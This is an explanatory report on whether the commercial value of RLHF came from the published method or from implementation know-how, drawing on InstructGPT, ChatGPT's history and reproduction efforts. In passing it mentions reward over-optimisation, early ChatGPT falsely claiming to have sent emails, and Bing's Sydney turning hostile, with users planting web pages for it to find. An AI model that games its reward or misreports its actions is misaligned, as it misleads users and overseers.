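# Did ideas or implementation know-how carry the commercial value of human-feedback training?

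## What is human-feedback training, and what would it mean for an idea or know-how to carry its value?

Human-feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues, into an assistant by training it on people's judgments of its answers. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model that had also gone through post-training, which covers all training after the base model is finished, answered in a full sentence and added that Bush served two terms.

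*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard form of human-feedback training, which researchers first used on Atari games and simulated robots. Others soon applied it to summarising text. OpenAI described InstructGPT, the first broad application to written instructions, in early 2022, and launched ChatGPT late that year. By 2023 human-feedback training was a key component of assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Competitors could therefore read about the method before ChatGPT existed, and people dispute whether the commercial value lay in the method or in the engineering needed to make it work.

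### The pipeline in three steps

The version of human-feedback training that became standard comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers, people paid to write or compare answers, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate those responses. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

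Judging an answer is easier than writing one, and the second step exploits that. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt and labelers rank them. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine at a time, so a single ranking could yield as many as 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. On these pairs, known as preference data, the developer trains a reward model: a copy of the fine-tuned model whose last layer now outputs one number, a score. Training minimises this loss:

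$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. The reward model's score for an answer is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability.

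Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer the labeler preferred and 0.2 to the other. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first answer is 73%. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the second answer, the loss would have been $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores toward the opposite order. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores so that the labelers' own written answers scored zero on average.

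In the third step the fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm published in 2017. The aim is to choose the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

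$P$ is a collection of prompts without human labels, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that frozen model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that training has made twenty times as likely loses about 0.3 points, so a score of 1.2 counts as 0.9.

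The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labelers. A model trained too hard to raise its score can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, which repaired drops in the model's scores on standard language tests. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons.

Lambert writes that much of the "human" feedback now comes from other models, and that developers use a growing share of their computing power to train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which need no reward model.

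### Four things that could carry the value

Two formulas and a page of explanation are enough to state the method. A company needs more than that to sell an assistant, and some of the additional things it needs are easier for competitors to get than others.

The published method consists of the objective, steps and results stated in a paper. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper on who profits from an innovation, Teece calls the conditions that let an innovator keep the profits a "regime of appropriability". In a tight regime, the technology is fairly easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example of a loose regime is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for linear programming, which its inventor could hardly stop anyone from using. The human-feedback objective is also published mathematics, and looks much closer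 to the simplex algorithm than to the syrup formula.

Codified detail is implementation knowledge written down in code, settings, labeling instructions or datasets, whether or not it is public. A small example shows how it differs from the method. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an earlier OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. The original paper's formula for the random starting weights of the reward model's last layer lacked a square root that appeared in OpenAI's released code, so a reader needed the code to notice and correct the error.

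Tacit know-how is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and a medical student who has memorised the symptoms in a textbook cannot diagnose until he has practised at the bedside. Polanyi allowed that study can make some of this knowledge explicit. Film of a skilled worker's movements will reveal parts of the skill, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them.

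The best-known evidence that this matters in technical work comes from a study of how laboratories learned to build a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The laser was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet none of the scientists he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Of the twelve links he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long stay. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working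 laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

Collins explained one way this happened in a *Physics Today* Q&A decades later. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, whereas someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long, which made its inductance too high for the laser to work. People could also learn from experience which instructions to ignore. One laboratory spent perhaps six months and £2,000 failing to machine its electrodes to the curve that the equations specified, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

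Some of what looked tacit was only secret. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins later studied a measurement that Western physicists took twenty years to repeat. The resulting paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), distinguishes concealed knowledge from deeper kinds, including things a person can only show and habits whose importance neither teacher nor pupil has noticed. This report counts an AI company's secret settings as codified detail because, unlike a skill, they can be sent in an email.

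The laser comparison may carry over only partly to human-feedback training. Collins himself warned that a new experimental field was an unusually favourable place to find tacit knowledge. Training code is also easier to copy than a laser, because copying a file doesn't depend on getting physical details right, such as the length of a lead. The closer parallels are in judgment, such as telling whether a batch of comparisons is any good or when to distrust a rising score. Ouyang and colleagues report one such decision. They ran the first step for 16 passes through the examples, although error on examples held back from training, the usual warning sign, began to worsen after one pass. They continued because human ratings kept improving. A newcomer following standard practice might well have stopped too early. Publishing the number turned this piece of know-how into a codified detail that anyone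 could copy.

Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to profit from a method, such as a strong base model, computing power, users and a brand. Teece separates generic assets, which a firm can buy or rent without tailoring them to the innovation, from specialised ones, where the dependence between asset and innovation runs one way, and "cospecialized" ones, where it runs both ways. Computing power is mostly generic. Users of an assistant look cospecialised, because they come for the assistant and their requests help to train the next one. The InstructGPT project already relied partly on such requests. Labelers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the raw model, but most of the later prompts came from people trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website.

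In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply this framework to generative AI as a whole. They expect lasting protection from rivals to come from control of complementary assets, not from patents or secrecy. They list six such assets: computing, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and improvement from users' activity. This is a forecast based on the history of other industries, and some of the assets, such as safety procedures, could equally count as know-how.

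### Value to users and advantage over rivals

In this dispute, "value" can mean value to users or advantage over rivals. Value to users is how much better the trained assistant is for them than its base model. Advantage over rivals is what a company can earn because competitors cannot match its assistant. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) starts from the tension between the two: a firm will invest in research only if it can keep enough of the return, but consumers gain more when competitors can imitate and improve on the result.

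Suppose people would pay up to 20 dollars a month for an assistant and nothing for the raw model it is built on. A single seller can charge close to 20 dollars. If five companies sell equally good assistants, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running them, and users keep most of the benefit. The training method is worth as much to users as before, but it gives no seller an advantage.

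Something close to this happened to the British firm EMI, one of Teece's main cases. EMI developed the CAT scanner, by his account the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. It introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and was out of the business by the eighth year. Conversely, a little extra skill in training may benefit users only slightly and still decide which company they choose, if most of them pick whichever assistant is best that month.

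Comparing a model before and after human-feedback training measures the training's value to users, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had anything its competitors lacked. Evidence on that has to come from what happened when others tried the same training.

### What each hypothesis predicts

In this dispute, the "idea" is the published method, and "know-how" is tacit skill plus any codified detail a company keeps private. The value could also lie in complementary assets, which both sides can overlook. Each of these three sources would leave different evidence.

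| If the advantage lay mainly in | Readers of the papers would | Money would buy | Staff moves would |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published method | catch up within months, given a comparable base model | labelers' hours and computing time, at ordinary prices | make little difference |
| Codified detail | lag until the code, settings or data came out, then catch up quickly | the detail itself, as a dataset or a licence | matter once, since one well-informed recruit could bring most of it |
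| Tacit know-how | stall even with code and data in hand | experienced teams, or a vendor that employs them | matter a great deal, provided the movers had done the work themselves |
| Complementary assets | catch up only if they already had the base model, the computing power and the users | whatever is for rent; users and reputation only slowly | matter little without the assets to go with them |

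The first row describes an advantage that barely outlasts publication. If the idea carried most of the value, users should have gained a great deal, and OpenAI's lead should have been short or come from something else.

Several of these signs are easy to misread. A company that catches up soon after hiring from a rival may have gained a skill or only a list of settings. We can tell it gained a skill only if others with the same settings but no such recruit still fail. Large payments to a data vendor could pay for scarce expertise or simply for the wages of many people. A university group might fail to reproduce a result because it lacks an asset, a strong base model, and that failure would not be evidence about skill.

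The answer may also depend on the date. Collins describes how difficult procedures become routine. People talk, understanding improves, the skill spreads, and eventually someone packages the procedure so that users no longer need the skill. Public training libraries are packages of this kind. DPO, a later method that learns directly from preference data without a separate reward model, is also one in a way. If know-how gave the early leaders their advantage, the gap between them and careful readers of the papers should have been widest around 2022 and should have narrowed as such tools appeared. An advantage based on users and computing power would not necessarily have narrowed over the same period.

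## How much of ChatGPT's appeal came from human-feedback training?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up in the first five days. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

Human-feedback training is only one explanation for ChatGPT's appeal. ChatGPT also ran on a stronger base model than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It was free, and people could use it through a chat window instead of the programming interface that earlier models had. If these other factors account for most of the appeal, human-feedback training created little commercial value, and it hardly matters whether that value came from the idea or the know-how.

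### What labelers preferred

The best-controlled evidence is the InstructGPT experiment. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had excluded from training. Labelers compared the answers, usually with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and also rated each answer from 1 to 7. They saw only text, so a website or price could not influence their judgments. The large InstructGPT also started from the same base model as the large GPT-3.

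Labelers preferred the large InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus three points. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

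Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, though, because experienced users would put a few worked examples before a question to make a helpful answer the natural continuation. Two of the InstructGPT paper's authors competed for an hour each to write the best such prefix, and the winner was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with that prefix 71% of the time, plus or minus four points.

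Inverting the formula that turns reward-model scores into probabilities gives a rough estimate of how much the prefix helped. A preference of 85% corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and 71% to a difference of 0.90, so a good prefix closed about half the gap between the two models. Skilled users could therefore get part of the benefit through prompting. Most of ChatGPT's users had presumably never used a base model, so 85% is the more relevant figure for them.

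Ouyang and colleagues ranked supervised fine-tuning above prompting, and reinforcement learning with PPO above supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred the finished model to the one with supervised fine-tuning alone 73% of the time. (By the same arithmetic, that is a difference of 1.02, which would put the supervised model slightly behind prompted GPT-3, so the scale allows only rough comparisons.) InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks.

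Human-feedback training added only about 1.8% to the computing used to train GPT-3. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60. These figures leave out the labelers' pay and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues write that those costs were also a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, more human-feedback training was a better use of money than a larger model.

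The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 held up across different labelers and prompts. Most of the labelers who judged the models had also supplied training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes, but a second group who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

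It is harder to draw conclusions about ChatGPT's appeal from this experiment. The labelers judged answers to other people's requests, and only 8.4% of the requests in the main comparison dataset were chat. Their preferences show that training made the answers much better, but not how many members of the public would have used the model or paid for it.

### Exam scores barely moved

Human-feedback training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% for the base model, before this training, and 74.0% for the finished model. Scores on individual exams went up or down, but OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. The comparison leaves out essays and other written answers, where a model that follows instructions has an unfair advantage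 over one that doesn't.

OpenAI had described InstructGPT similarly in its 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, writing that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. More recent work on a different kind of training suggests the same. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left a model's scores on six general tests essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by four to eight points.

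A better base model raised exam scores sharply but had a more modest effect on which answers people preferred. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth, and both had gone through post-training. But when OpenAI showed labelers both models' answers to 5,214 user prompts without identifying the models, they preferred GPT-4's answer on only 70.2% of the prompts. That is slightly below the 73% preference for InstructGPT over its imitation-only version. The prompts and labelers were different, so the two percentages don't settle which change was bigger, but they suggest that a person with an everyday request could notice a round of human-feedback training about as readily as a new generation of base model.

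Any comparison of the rival explanations has to separate the effects of a stronger base model from those of human-feedback training. GPT-3.5 determined how much ChatGPT knew and how well it could write code, but whether someone could benefit from that by typing a plain question depended on post-training.

### Was imitation nearly as good?

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, people openly disputed how much RLHF had contributed. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, and some people concerned about AI safety argued that this work had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now." He argued that imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with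 many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said in the comments that he was very confused by this, since "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF." He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Neither man was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own work against the charge that it had done harm, and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

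Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the amount of money than it first appeared. Once Habryka explained that he meant 10 billion out of a total of 200 to 500 billion, Christiano said he would probably agree. They still disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and Habryka did not.

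Habryka's opening claim was wrong as stated. GPT-3.5 was a considerably better base model than GPT-3, as Christiano pointed out. OpenAI had also offered instruction-following models to developers since January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and had made them the default in January 2022.

InstructGPT's results also seem to contradict Christiano's claim about imitation, since labelers preferred the fully trained model to the imitation-only model 73% of the time. But the imitation-only model had learned from answers that people wrote. In a stronger form of imitation, the model writes many answers, labelers grade them, and the developer trains the model to imitate those with top marks. OpenAI used this method, which it called FeedME, to train text-davinci-002. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and PPO. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a public test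 of what reinforcement learning added to a commercial model.

The data vendor Scale AI ran such a comparison for *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* It asked both models to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four labelled examples, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and roughly matched what the older model achieved with examples. The newer model was also much better at rhyme and metre. When both had to explain their labels, Scale's workers preferred the newer model's explanations about 75% of the time, even though only the older model had an example to follow. The newer model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared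 with the older model's 23.

Text-davinci-003 improved most over the older model when users gave it no help, which is how most people later used ChatGPT. Scale AI had a reason to advertise this gain because it had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback used to train the model. Christiano, who had also seen comparisons of the two models, called the differences "real but modest".

PPO may not account for all of the gain. OpenAI said in its notes on its models that it generally trained each one on the best datasets available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may also have had better examples and comparisons, or even a different base model. And text-davinci-002 had already learned from human judgments, which determined the answers it was trained to imitate. One participant in the discussion argued that repeating this cycle of judgment and imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning.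 The comparison therefore provides some evidence about the effect of the reward model and PPO, but very little about what would be lost without any human judgments.

Christiano's case is fairly good, then, if "imitation" includes imitating answers that people have graded. That case concerns which algorithm OpenAI needed, and it doesn't reduce the value of human feedback, because the grading is human feedback. If "imitation" means only imitating human-written answers, InstructGPT's results are evidence against his case, and he conceded in the exchange that supervised fine-tuning "is worse".

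### The chat format and free access

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Both models came from the GPT-3.5 family and were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the presence of that training can't explain why ChatGPT became a household name while text-davinci-003 interested developers.

Christiano's explanation was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for many people to try. He added that the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, until ChatGPT showed them all at once. OpenAI staff gave a similar account in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, but admitted that nobody at OpenAI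 understood why ChatGPT had gone viral. John Schulman, a co-founder who led the project, said that ChatGPT hardly differed from the earlier models on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable."

People inside OpenAI had been underwhelmed by ChatGPT for much the same reason. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that "None of us were that enamored by it." In the autumn of 2022 the company shelved the chatbot to work on more specialised products, then returned to it in November after those failed to catch on internally. Employees had been using instruction-following models for well over a year, so they were comparing ChatGPT with its immediate predecessor, while most of the public had nothing to compare it with.

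The chat format affected the training as well as the packaging. Schulman described how in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). He had worked on WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so his team decided to make the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much. Later they mixed their chat data with data from the instruction-following project.

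The older project had asked labelers to decide what it meant to complete a piece of text in a nice or helpful way, a task Schulman called poorly defined and confusing for both the labelers and the model. With chat, people already had a sense of what a helpful robot should be like, so the labelers found the task easier and the model acquired a more coherent personality. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact."

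Some of the benefit of the chat format therefore reached users through human-feedback training, which makes it difficult to assign each a separate percentage of the appeal. If a useful assistant needed both good training and easy access, removing either would have removed most of the appeal, so most of it could be credited to each. One reader of Christiano's post gave the example of two co-founders who would never have started a company without each other. If each is credited with everything that would not have happened without them, their contributions add up to twice what the company achieved. Similarly, Habryka could be right that ChatGPT would have flopped without RLHF, and Christiano could be right that RLHF had made no great impression on the public without a free chat window. The reception of text-davinci-003 supports Christiano's claim. Evidence for Habryka's would have to come from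 a chatbot with everything except RLHF.

### The case of Sydney

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Users soon found that the chatbot, which became known by its code name, Sydney, could turn hostile. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it to imitate chat transcripts, without RLHF. If Branwen was right, Habryka argued, RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product.

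Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the argument rested on a guess. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. It also often repeated itself. One participant noted that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's chatbot LaMDA did this, though neither had gone through RLHF, and suspected that Microsoft had just done its supervised training badly. Habryka thought that plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

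A further difficulty is that erratic behaviour may have been common in early attempts to turn a more powerful base model into an assistant, with or without reinforcement learning. Schulman said in his interview that OpenAI finished training the GPT-4 base model in August 2022 and first fine-tuned it with the methods of its instruction-following project, which he called the company's flagship reinforcement-learning effort. He said the results could be amazing but were unreliable, and the model sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs." OpenAI told Heaven that Bing's chatbot ran on one of its next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search.

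Habryka has a point that a firm deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. A preference rate such as InstructGPT's 85% is an average, so a rare disaster would barely change it. Another participant guessed that RLHF beats imitation only slightly at producing good answers but by more at avoiding bad ones. What OpenAI's staff told Heaven lends this some support. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests simply through training on human preferences. The stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" also emerged because labelers ranked answers containing it highly, not because anyone wrote it in.

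Small amounts of extra data could also fix some bad behaviour, which fits Christiano's remark about cruder techniques. Early versions of ChatGPT would falsely claim to have sent an email or called a car. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to correct this, and that the correction generalised to other abilities it lacked.

### Could outsiders have built it?

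Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning tools OpenAI already offered customers. "Not exactly," he replied. He didn't remember whether customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5. If they could, he thought they could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers, because a model may not be capable of matching excellent answers. Without reinforcement learning, they would have needed several rounds of editing the model's own outputs and training it on the corrected versions. He said this could have come "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial."

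He thought anyone could also have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with less work, by putting a chat interface on the RLHF-trained model that OpenAI released shortly before it. That model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at sticking to facts and recognising its own limits.

This is Schulman's recollection, and nobody ran the experiment. Still, he was the lead author of the PPO paper and had led the work on ChatGPT, so he had little reason to play down how difficult or important reinforcement learning was. An online profile, TeamDay's *John Schulman*, quotes a bolder estimate that "with full hindsight", a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. Full hindsight would include both the published ideas and every setting and trick that OpenAI learned later, so the remark suggests that knowledge was scarcer than money or machines, but it doesn't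 show which kind of knowledge was scarce.

The answer he gave Patel is more useful for that purpose. It implies that a team with access to GPT-3.5 could have got most of the way to ChatGPT's quality with labelers, patience and a simpler training method than OpenAI's. Any secret skill in reinforcement learning would account for only the remainder. But the outsiders he describes start with OpenAI's base model or, in the shortcut, with a model OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. A rival company in 2022 had to supply its own base model and work out the rest from the papers.

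## What did the papers disclose, and could outsiders reproduce the results from them?

OpenAI disclosed the most about human-feedback training in 2019 and 2020, before it had an assistant to sell. By the time ChatGPT came out, a rival could read the full training objective and most of the settings, run some of the original code and download two large sets of human comparisons. But open reproductions of the main language-model results did not appear until 2023.

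### What each release contained

The loss for training the reward model was public from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave it along with adjustments that had helped, such as averaging several reward models and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. One appendix listed the settings, and another reproduced the exact instructions to contractors. The tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, though, and the contractors compared video clips lasting a second or two.

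Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text and added the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They released training code, but it worked only with a model of 124 million parameters, about a sixth the size of the one in their main experiments. They also published their labeling instructions, a few lines per task, but wrote that these "do not completely define the task" because labelers had also learned from about 50 comparisons made by the researchers.

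Their account of what went wrong was probably as useful to competitors as the code. Collecting labels continuously while the model trained had made the system hard to debug and let poor labels through, so they recommended collecting labels in batches. They had also tried and failed several times to make the reward model and the language model share one network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to batches and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They also released their 1.3-billion-parameter models, with code to run them but not to train them.

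OpenAI was less open with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues described the labelers, datasets and three training steps at length, and wrote that their method followed the two earlier text papers. But OpenAI did not release the comparisons, training code or models. About a month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described a similar assistant built at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They published their helpfulness comparisons, promised to publish the harmlessness ones, and hoped such releases would become standard practice, but Anthropic withheld its code and models.

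OpenAI announced ChatGPT on a short web page, saying it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the training method, the data and the size of the model, citing competition and safety.

| Work | Objective | Settings | Code | Labeling instructions | Preference data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
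| Games and robots, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Text continuation and summaries, 2019 | Yes | Yes | For a small model | Yes, without the worked examples | Some | Small model only |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Yes | Yes | For running models only | In part | Yes | 1.3B models only |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Yes | In part | No | Yes, and brief | Yes | No |
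| ChatGPT, 2022 | By reference to InstructGPT | No | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Named only | No | No | No | No | No |

The training objective was public throughout, and most of what OpenAI withheld from 2022 onward was detail that could have been written down. In practice, patents did not stop others from using the method. Anthropic publicly described its own version in April 2022, and several groups have since released complete implementations for free.

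### Early attempts

Matthew Rahtz reproduced part of the 2017 work alone, as a side project, and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. He wrote the first version of the code fairly quickly, but getting it to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long.

His worst bug was in how he rescaled rewards and images. It delayed him by a couple of months because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout, and he found it almost by accident after noticing a small inconsistency. Near the end, he discovered that settings he had thought reliable worked in only one run out of three. His lessons were largely about judgment. He advised readers to take small surprises seriously and to think for much longer before starting a ten-hour run.

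His results were modest. According to the notes on his code, *learning from human preferences*, his agent learned Pong from preferences supplied by a program instead of a person. He used human preferences only for Enduro, a driving game. Still, the project cost him about $850 in computing, so one determined person could acquire the necessary skill cheaply.

Experienced teams made errors that were just as hard to see. While tidying their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

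Outsiders could start more easily on the 2019 work because they had its code. By about 2020, Leandro von Werra had rebuilt the sentiment task, which trains a model to continue a passage cheerfully, in a different programming library. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reproduced the work more closely, matching OpenAI's learning curves almost exactly on the sentiment task and on a similar one that rewarded vivid description. They first had to get the original code running, but part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, and the code ran on only one type of machine, which Amazon rented out for about $31 an hour.

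The strangest difference Huang and colleagues found was in how two software libraries implement Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. Adam divides each adjustment by a running measure of recent gradients plus a small constant, which prevents division by almost zero. Early in training, the same constant has much less effect in PyTorch, which they used, than in TensorFlow, which OpenAI had used, so PyTorch's first adjustments are larger. After two passes of training, the PyTorch model had moved about six times as far from its starting point as OpenAI's, measured by an approximate Kullback–Leibler divergence. This made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 model but destabilised the largest.

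OpenAI could hardly have warned anyone about this, because its library happened to behave well and its researchers had no reason to notice the constant. Similarly, neither teacher nor pupil in Collins's laboratories had noticed the importance of some of their habits. Here, though, once someone had found the remedy, they could write it down in a few lines of code.

The team left out the 2019 paper's harder summarization tasks. One run took almost four days, or nearly $3,000 at that hourly rate. The reward rose during training, but the summaries were poor. The team could not reproduce the behaviour OpenAI had reported, in which the model copied well-chosen sentences from the source, and called the training "brittle".

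### Reproducing the 2020 summarization result

The first public attempt to reproduce the 2020 result came in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Weights & Biases' tutorial *Implementing RLHF* used OpenAI's released comparisons, GPT-J (a freely available base model with 6 billion parameters), and trlX, a free training library from a research group called CarperAI. As training went on, the reward rose and scores on an automatic measure of overlap with human summaries fell, as OpenAI had also found. But the tutorial included no human ratings, so it did not establish that people would prefer the summaries.

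In December 2023, the developers of the trlX library reported results from their own human-feedback training (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023). At about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, human annotators preferred summaries from models trained with PPO to those from the supervised models they started from more than 70% of the time. The developers also trained assistants on Anthropic's released data and called the gains comparable to those in the original work. Results depended heavily on a few choices, including batches of at least 128 examples and a particular way of rescaling rewards.

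Other groups had been working on the same instability. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) examined which components of PPO kept training stable and concluded that limits on how much the model could change mattered most. A shorter version of that work, *Delve into PPO*, lists reward design, interaction with the environment and the training of the agent among the obstacles.

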